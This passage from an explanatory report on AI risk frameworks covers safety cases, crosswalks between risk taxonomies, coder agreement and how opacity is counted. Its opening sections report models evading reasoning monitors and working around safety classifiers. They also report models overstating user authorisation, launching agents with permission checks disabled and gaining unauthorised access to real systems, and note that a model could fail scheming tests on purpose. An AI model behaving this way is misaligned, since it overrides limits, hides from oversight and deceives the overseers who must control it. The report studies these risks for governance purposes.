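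Monitoring may also become harder. It often relies on a model's written reasoning, which can omit things that influenced the answer. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) says the model is among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

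The same document reports that monitoring during internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and sometimes overstating what a user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model also launched other agents with their permission checks disabled. Together, these behaviours made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses monitored, and tests before internal use might have missed failures this rare. Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing goals of its own.

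Gradual release does not help if a model causes harm before release. This happened in three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, when Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Gradual release also works poorly for models with public weights, because a company cannot take back a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The developer of such a model has to find its faults before release, so not understanding the network is a greater risk than it is for a service that the company can switch off.

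The July incidents also show that knowing about a problem is not enough. Anthropic attributed them, together with the UK institute's, to a failure of operational security and to two model faults it had described in earlier system cards: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

### What safety cases and Parliament ask for

In a safety case, a developer must connect its evidence to specific claims, which is a good way to find where a lack of understanding matters. Part of a safety case for the assistant might look like this.

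| Claim | Evidence the company has | What is still in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant seldom fails at ordinary jobs | 10,000 tests and some weeks of staff use | Little, if the tests resemble the jobs |
| It refuses dangerous requests however people word them | Tests in the testers' own wording | Whether its refusals depend on phrasing |
| It behaves the same when it does not recognise a test | A comparison of tests with staff use | Behaviour in dangerous situations that staff never met |
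| A filter would stop a dangerous answer | Attempts by outside testers to get past the filter | Whether the filter and the assistant share a weakness |

Interpretability could help with every claim except perhaps the one about ordinary jobs. The company could also make the case depend less on the network, for instance by releasing a version that cannot discuss chemistry at all or by building a filter from different examples.

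Researchers at Google DeepMind showed in *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* that some safety cases do not require understanding a model's internals. The paper addresses scheming, in which a model knowingly and deceptively pursues a goal its developer did not intend. The researchers reasoned that a model could scheme successfully only if it could work out facts about its own deployment and find ways around oversight, and they built tests of both abilities. A model that fails these tests very likely cannot scheme successfully, so the developer does not need to know whether it has a hidden goal. The paper makes this safety case for the latest Gemini models at the time.

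This is a counterexample to the idea that only interpretability can rule out a hidden danger. But the safety case no longer holds once models are capable enough to pass the tests, and the recent findings on evaluation awareness and covert tasks suggest that this is happening. A model might also fail the tests on purpose, although doing so convincingly would require much of the ability they measure. The method also covers only scheming. An assistant that has learned the wrong rule about phrasing would appear safe on these tests but could still give out dangerous instructions.

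A safety case also needs a standard for how much doubt is acceptable. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents, but still released the new model. Anthropic considered analyses of the model's internals when judging how reliable its assessment was, but it changed the rating because of the incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that such judgements rest on an overall impression of many results and don't clearly state which result would have changed the decision, though he thinks most of the decisions are good. A developer could meet part of this complaint by writing down before the audit what finding would stop the release.

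*Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. These include no safety evidence before release, no independent verification of companies' claims, and no powers to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also wants definitions of acceptable risk, legal powers to access models, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. It suggests that Britain may need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside more specific rules. It argues that a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept.

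A rule can require evidence before release without requiring interpretability. No leading model would pass if its developer had to understand it fully, but if good scores on any set of tests were enough, the company could release the assistant with the question about phrasing unanswered. A workable rule would probably ask for more evidence where a failure could do more harm, and require the developer to say which of its claims would be false if the model had learned something other than what the tests were meant to measure.

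Other bodies put more weight on testing. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls reliable testing the foundation for release decisions, and proposes internal evaluation, qualified third-party assessment and mandatory government testing of the most advanced models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) reports that capabilities have advanced faster than several of the practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The institute does not seek to impose requirements, and the Commons committee notes that it is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation to see models before release.

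An outside tester's access matters as much as the tester's identity. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the evaluation organisation METR assessed that section of the company's August 2026 report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and that the company could have vetoed publication, though it did not do so and redacted nothing. They could judge whether Anthropic's reasoning followed from its evidence, but they could not run their own tests or look inside the model. They expect different terms in future.

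## How entries are compared across frameworks

A company that sells one assistant in several countries would like to examine it once and use the results everywhere. Its test records and interpretability studies might be relevant to the EU's code of practice, TC260's framework and the IBM atlas that some of its customers use. But the same evidence will work for all three only if their entries on opacity describe the same problem, which is hard to tell from the entries' names.

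Slattery and colleagues borrow two terms from psychology. The jingle error is treating different risks as one because they share a name, and the jangle error is treating one risk as several because it has several names.

Both errors can occur when comparing entries on opacity. Schnitzer and colleagues list "Inappropriate transparency to end users", and IBM lists "Lack of model transparency". For the power-grid fault detector, a dashboard of input data would largely address Schnitzer and colleagues' entry but leave much of IBM's unaddressed, because IBM also means a lack of insight into the model's inner workings. Treating the two as one risk would therefore be a jingle error. "Risks of explainability", from China's TC260, and "lack of interpretability", from the UK government, both refer mainly to people being unable to follow what happens inside a large neural network. Someone who searched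 a database for "interpretability" could miss the TC260 entry, which would be a jangle error.

For a company about to release a model, a jingle error is usually worse than a jangle error, because it can lead the company to consider a problem solved when it has solved a different one. A jangle error may lead two teams to do the same work.

### Coding entries into one taxonomy

The MIT team compared frameworks indirectly, by placing the entries from all of them in one set of subdomains.

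This saves a great deal of work. Comparing 74 frameworks directly, two at a time, would take

74 × 73 / 2 = 2,701 comparisons

whereas coding each into a common taxonomy takes only 74. The drawback is that nobody compares two entries in the same subdomain with each other. A secret lending rule and a published neural network both fit the definition of 7.4, but they have little else in common.

The result also depends on the taxonomy chosen. The 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues has no category for opacity, so someone coding IBM's "Unexplainable output" into it would have to leave the entry out or force it into a category such as misinformation.

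Researchers increasingly use language models to classify entries. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the risks that developers mention in model cards (short documents describing a model) with the MIT repository's risks and with incidents in the news. A language model classified each incident three times, and the researchers kept the categories it chose at least twice. Repetition removes some random errors but not consistent ones. A model that classifies every mention of a secret algorithm as a governance problem will probably do so all three times.

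### Crosswalks with stated relations

A crosswalk directly matches the entries of one framework to those of another. The simplest kind only lists pairs, so readers can't tell whether two entries are identical or barely related. NIST's 2024 report IR 8477 addresses this with a method based on set theory, the mathematics of collections.

The person making the crosswalk takes an element from one document (the focal document) and looks for related elements in another (the reference document). They compare the two elements by wording, meaning or function, and choose one of five relations. They can also score the strength of the relation from 0 to 10. The relations are listed below, where A is what the focal element covers and B is what the reference element covers.

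| Relation | In symbols | Example with opacity |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A = B | Two frameworks that adopt the same definition |
| Subset of | A ⊂ B | IBM's "Unexplainable output" compared with MIT's 7.4 |
| Superset of | A ⊃ B | MIT's 7.4 compared with IBM's "Unexplainable output" |
| Intersects with | A and B share something, and each has something the other lacks | IBM's "Lack of model transparency" compared with MIT's 7.4 |
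| No relationship | A ∩ B = ∅ | MIT's 7.4 compared with its subdomain on environmental harm |

The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) applies this method to NIST's profile of generative AI. It matches the actions NIST recommends to a catalogue of security and compliance controls. One NIST action calls for a plan to test for misuse in cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction before a highly capable model is developed. The mapping classifies this action as a subset of the catalogue's control on testing AI and gives the relationship a strength of 10.

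The actions on transparency match less well. NIST suggests that organisations document the origin and history of training data. The mapping lists this action as intersecting, with a strength of 5, with a general AI governance control that calls for "transparent" policies on AI risk. An organisation could publish transparent policies and still not know where its training data came from, so a reader who relied on the shared word would make a jingle error.

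Another suggested action is for a company's inventory of AI systems to include the provenance of data, known issues and the people responsible for oversight. The mapping lists no control related to this action. This is more useful than another vague overlap, because a company can see from it that following the catalogue will not by itself produce those records.

"Intersects with" is the least informative of the five relations because it doesn't specify what the two elements share. The strength score adds little. The mapping gives one "subset of" relation a 10 and another a 5, so the score is evidently judged separately from the relation. For opacity, a sentence explaining the overlap would be more useful than a number. For example, both entries might cover missing documentation, while only one covers the network's inner workings.

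### Vocabularies that software can read

If a crosswalk exists only as a document, someone has to reread it whenever a framework changes. Several groups therefore publish their entries in formats that software can search and combine. A common one is SKOS, a World Wide Web Consortium standard that gives each concept a permanent identifier and links it to others as an exact, close, broad, narrow or related match.

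Galdon Clavell and colleagues label the matches between their taxonomy and other frameworks by type. They match their entry on leaks of personal data to seven frameworks and call four of the matches exact, including those with the MIT subdomain on privacy and IBM's entry on revealing personal information in output. They call two others close, and they call the match with an article of the EU's AI Act narrow.

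The exact matches seem too strong. In SKOS, if A exactly matches B and B exactly matches C, software may conclude that A exactly matches C. It could infer that the MIT subdomain and IBM's entry are interchangeable, even though the MIT subdomain also covers systems that correctly infer private facts about people and the loss of confidential intellectual property. With opacity, a few careless exact matches could lead software to treat publishing a document as equivalent to understanding a network. Close matches don't chain together like this, so they are safer when there is any doubt.

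The direction of a match is also easy to get wrong, because "narrow match" in SKOS means that the *other* concept is narrower, while "subset of" in NIST's method means that the element being matched is narrower.

Permanent identifiers help when definitions change. Galdon Clavell and colleagues have broadened their entry on personal data and renamed it "sensitive-information-leakage". The old identifier redirects to the new entry. They also record which version of the taxonomy each test used. Someone still has to recheck the entry's old matches with other frameworks, because the broader definition may no longer fit them.

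A list of matches doesn't show what kind of item each entry is, which is often the main difference between frameworks' entries for opacity. Golpayegani and colleagues address this problem with an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things and the relations between them. Their AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) has separate classes for a risk source, a risk, a consequence and an impact. A companion, the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR), supplies more specific terms for each class. They based both on ISO standards and the AI Act, working through seven versions of the Act as legislators amended it. AIRO and VAIR are now part of the W3C's Data Privacy Vocabulary, which previously covered only data protection.

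With AIRO, the company could record the assistant's problem as a chain:

- source: a network whose refusals nobody can explain
- risk: an undetected flaw in those refusals
- consequence: instructions for making a toxic gas
- impact: injuries

A regulator could then search for every risk that has opacity as a source, including risks whose main category is weapons or fraud. The MIT database doesn't support this search because it doesn't record how risks interact. Golpayegani and colleagues also point out that the MIT team provides its taxonomy as spreadsheets, which they don't count as machine-readable. A program that opens the spreadsheet can't determine from the label "7.4" whether an item is a source or a consequence.

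An ontology does not settle disagreements about meaning. If one official records poor documentation as a source of risk and another records it as a consequence, the software will accept both. Golpayegani and colleagues note that the technical standards meant to support the AI Act may not use its terms consistently.

IBM's Risk Atlas Nexus, open-source software that accompanies the atlas, links IBM's risks to those in other taxonomies, including MIT's and NIST's, and stores the matches as SKOS relations. It also connects risks to tests and mitigations, and can use a language model to suggest which risks apply to a planned use. An engineer could start from "Unexplainable output" and follow the links to related entries in other taxonomies. But a missing link could mean either that two entries are unrelated or that nobody has compared them. NIST's method avoids this ambiguity by including "no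 relationship" as an explicit option.

### Five entries compared with 7.4

The example below compares five entries with MIT's subdomain 7.4, "Lack of transparency or interpretability". An entry matches by name if its title contains "transparency" or "interpretability". The other columns compare what the entry is about, what kind of item it is, when it applies and whom it affects. The judgements in the last column are illustrative, and another coder might reasonably make one or two differently.

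| Entry | Name matches? | Notion | Kind of item | Timing | Who is affected | Relation to 7.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, 7.4 (for comparison) | – | People can't understand or explain a system's decisions | A condition and its effects | Any stage | Users, regulators, people correcting errors | – |
| Steimers and Schneider, "Degree of Transparency and Explainability" | Yes | How much suitable information people get, and how well a system expresses the factors behind its results | Source of risk | Coded as post-deployment | Stakeholders in general | Overlaps |
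| IBM, "Lack of training data transparency" | Yes | Nobody recorded how people collected, curated and used the data | Missing information | Mostly before release | People who assess or explain the model | Overlaps slightly |
| IBM, "Unexplainable output" | No | Nobody can precisely explain an output | Property of outputs | Testing and use | Users, validators, auditors | Narrower |
| TC260, "Risks of explainability" | No | People can't follow how a deep-learning system reaches its outputs | Risk inherent in the technology | Any stage | People who correct faults or assign responsibility | Narrower |
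| Schnitzer and colleagues, "Lack of explainability" | No | Developers can't see shortcomings in the data or the model | Hazard | Modelling | Developers | Narrower |

Only two of the five entries match by name. All five would match under a looser rule that accepted "explainability" as a synonym, so the result depends heavily on which terms count as a match.

Comparing the entries by what they describe, rather than by name, gives a different result. The entry on training data mostly doesn't match 7.4, because it concerns records rather than the system's decisions. Steimers and Schneider's entry matches in part. It covers explainability, but also whether people get suitable information of any kind, which goes beyond the decisions that 7.4 is about. The three entries whose names didn't match all describe some version of the problem in 7.4.

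Each framework's entry is a different kind of item. Steimers and Schneider describe a scale of transparency, and only its low end matches a lack of transparency. According to the record that PromptRiskDB reproduces, a low degree of transparency can create risks to fairness, security and accountability. TC260's entry is closest to the MIT definition because both include the difficulty of correcting errors and holding people accountable. But TC260's entry is narrower because it concerns deep learning, while MIT's 7.4 would also cover a simple lending rule that is kept secret.

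Entries that otherwise look alike can differ in timing. Schnitzer and colleagues place lack of explainability in the modelling stage, whereas the MIT team coded Steimers and Schneider's entry as post-deployment, so someone who filtered by stage would not see the two together.

None of the five entries is equal to 7.4. Three are narrower, and the two that matched by name are the weakest matches. A crosswalk based on titles can therefore include weak matches and miss stronger ones, though five entries are far too few to show how often this happens.

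The best match also depends on who is asking. A lawyer comparing duties to customers would care most about who is affected and might start with "Unexplainable output". Schnitzer and colleagues' entry would be more useful to the board member because it directs developers to look for hidden shortcomings before release.

### How far coders agree

All of these methods rely on somebody's judgement, so it matters whether other people would judge the same way. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

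κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned codes at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders classify the same 40 opacity entries by when the risk arises. The numbers are invented, but coder A's are close to the published totals for 7.4.

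| | Pre-deployment | Post-deployment | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A | 6 | 21 | 13 |
| Coder B | 12 | 18 | 10 |

They agree on 28 entries, so pₒ = 28/40 = 0.70. The agreement expected by chance is

pₑ = (6 × 12 + 21 × 18 + 13 × 10) / 40² = 580 / 1,600 ≈ 0.36

and therefore

κ = (0.70 − 0.3625) / (1 − 0.3625) ≈ 0.53

By a common convention this counts as moderate agreement, but coder A would report that 15% of the entries are pre-deployment and coder B would report 30%. A reader who saw only one of these results would not know how much the figure depends on the coder.

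The correction for chance matters most when one code dominates. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, shows MIT codes for 988 incidents, of which 958 are coded as post-deployment. Two coders who assigned timing codes at random in those proportions would agree about 94% of the time.

Nobody appears to have published a kappa for 7.4. Slattery and colleagues do report agreement for an earlier step, choosing which documents to include. Two researchers agreed on 21 of 23 records in a trial of the screening, and on every record in the 10% sample of full texts that they checked twice. This supports the choice of documents, but deciding whether a paper contains a risk taxonomy is easier than deciding when opacity arises.

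The nearest evidence comes from studies of incidents. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), people judged whether reports matched a description of a type of harm. Average agreement between two people, measured by kappa, was 0.56 for injuries involving autonomous vehicles and 0.68 for incidents involving chatbots. Agreement between a language model and a person was higher, at 0.69 and 0.81. The researchers had only three to six pairs of people per topic, and they call the comparison a sanity check rather than a proper test of whether the model is as good as a person.

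*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) uses a simpler measure for responses to incidents, such as investigations and court cases. Two annotators could each give a record several labels. The researchers divided the number of labels the annotators shared by the number that either had used:

931 / 1,417 ≈ 0.66

This measure, the Jaccard index, doesn't correct for chance agreement, so it can't be compared directly with kappa. A language model again agreed with each annotator more than the two annotators agreed with each other, scoring 0.76 with one and 0.81 with the other.

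A model and a person can agree closely and both be wrong. If both take "transparency" to mean disclosure, they will agree on the wrong code for an entry about neural networks. Agreement on 7.4 could also be lower than in these studies, because whether a car injured someone is a more concrete question than whether a network's opacity arises before deployment. Two outsiders could measure this by independently coding the 41 entries in 7.4, which would take about a day.

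### Opacity in incident reports

Researchers can compare how much attention each risk gets once incidents, laws and expert opinions have the same codes as the taxonomy entries. Opacity hardly appears in incident reports.

Of the 988 coded incidents in the AI Incident Database, 261 are in the MIT domain for safety, failures and limitations, and 253 of those are in subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness. That leaves eight incidents for the domain's four other subdomains, including the one for opacity. Opacity therefore accounts for at most 0.8% of the coded incidents, compared with 3% of the entries in the MIT repository.

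The newer tracker described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* covers 1,600 incidents and shows a similar pattern. The Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that the vast majority of incidents in domain 7 belong to subdomain 7.3. Only 2% of all incidents in the tracker are pre-deployment.

A language model assigned these codes, and it is unclear how well anyone has checked them. On one page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and promises an article on this. On another page, it says that a systematic validation study is not yet complete. Neither statement is specifically about 7.4, where a handful of errors could double the count or reduce it to zero.

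Even if every incident were coded correctly, the data would probably miss most of the harm that opacity contributes to, because reports usually start from a visible injury or loss. In the assistant's case, a coder would reasonably choose a subdomain about weapons or unreliable systems. With only one subdomain per incident, the entry would not show that the company had been unable to see the flaw.

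Incident reports often lack the details needed to notice opacity. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), written by people who edit these reports, describes uncertainty about the cause of incidents and the technical details of the systems as unavoidable. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* assigns severity scores to categories of harm such as physical injury, financial loss and privacy infringement, but not to opacity. Reporting is also voluntary, and nobody files a report when a company releases a model it doesn't understand and nothing goes wrong.

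Suppose that developers who understood their systems would have found and fixed the fault in 10% of the 253 robustness incidents. That would be about 25 incidents, three times the largest number that could now be classified under 7.4. The 10% is invented, and to estimate the real figure, investigators would have to ask what developers could have found. Counting every incident that involved a neural network would overstate the case for interpretability, because better ordinary tests would have revealed many of those faults.

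### Opacity in laws and expert ratings

Lawmakers appear to give opacity much more attention. AGORA is an archive of AI laws and policies from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In a pilot project, researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used it to code more than 950 AGORA documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* lists lack of transparency or interpretability among the three most covered subdomains. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's later version of this work, the *MIT AI Governance Map*, is based on more than 1,000 documents as of March 2026 and still lists lack of transparency among the top five.

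Six documents are weak evidence that a model can be trusted with a thousand, and validation is still under way. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* reports that the model applied "governance failure" so inaccurately that that risk's high ranking is unusable. The researchers also found that the model tends to mark documents as covering a risk when they only contain language about governance. Most of the documents are American, and many are only proposals, most of them federal.

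The result for opacity may also reflect a jingle error. A bill that requires companies to label chatbots, publish summaries of training data or report on their testing is about transparency in the ordinary sense. A coder could fairly count it towards a subdomain with "transparency" in its name, even though it would not help engineers understand a network. The high ranking is therefore decent evidence that legislators care about disclosure, but weak evidence that they are addressing the board member's problem.

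How often a risk appears in taxonomies or laws is also a poor measure of its severity, which depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A legislator may write about disclosure because it is familiar and easy to require, and a researcher may include a risk because earlier lists did. AI welfare, for example, appears in very few frameworks. One expert in Noetel's survey thought it more than 99.999% likely to be nothing, but added that if AI systems could suffer, the suffering might be many orders of magnitude worse than that of all factory farming.

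The survey also shows that concern and estimated severity can differ. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth of the 24 risks when experts chose the three that concerned them most, but 20th by severity. This may be partly because all the experts chose their top concerns from the whole list but rated severity only for risks in their own areas of expertise.

For opacity, the comments are more useful than the scores, because the experts disagreed about what they were rating. One wrote that a lack of transparency is not a meaningful risk to society "in itself", since other risks capture its effects better, and so gave it a low but nonzero chance of harm. Another chose it as a top concern because people can't tell whether a model is lying, and because models are often right for the wrong reasons and may then fail in unfamiliar situations. These two experts could agree on every fact about an assistant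 and still score opacity very differently, because only the second counts the harm that opacity allows as well as the harm it does alone.

A third expert wrote that black boxes had already caused deaths, and gave the Boeing crashes as an example. If this refers to the 737 MAX, the example doesn't fit, because the software was conventional flight-control code that Boeing's engineers could read. The pilots needed a description of the software, which Boeing had left out of their manual, and interpretability research would not have helped them.

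The scores are even harder to interpret because the experts estimated severity across ten areas of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms among them. An expert could therefore give opacity a high score only by imagining a further event, such as a misdiagnosis or an unforeseen cyberattack. The panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 5% for each of the 24 risks, including opacity, even assuming that governments and companies make pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks. A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

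That 5% should not be added to the figures for other risks, since the same deaths could count towards cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities and opacity. The researchers warn that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated, and they did not estimate the chance of at least one occurring. To find out how much opacity adds to the risk, they could ask experts for two estimates of the chance of a cyberattack, one for a model its developers understand and one for an otherwise identical model they don't.
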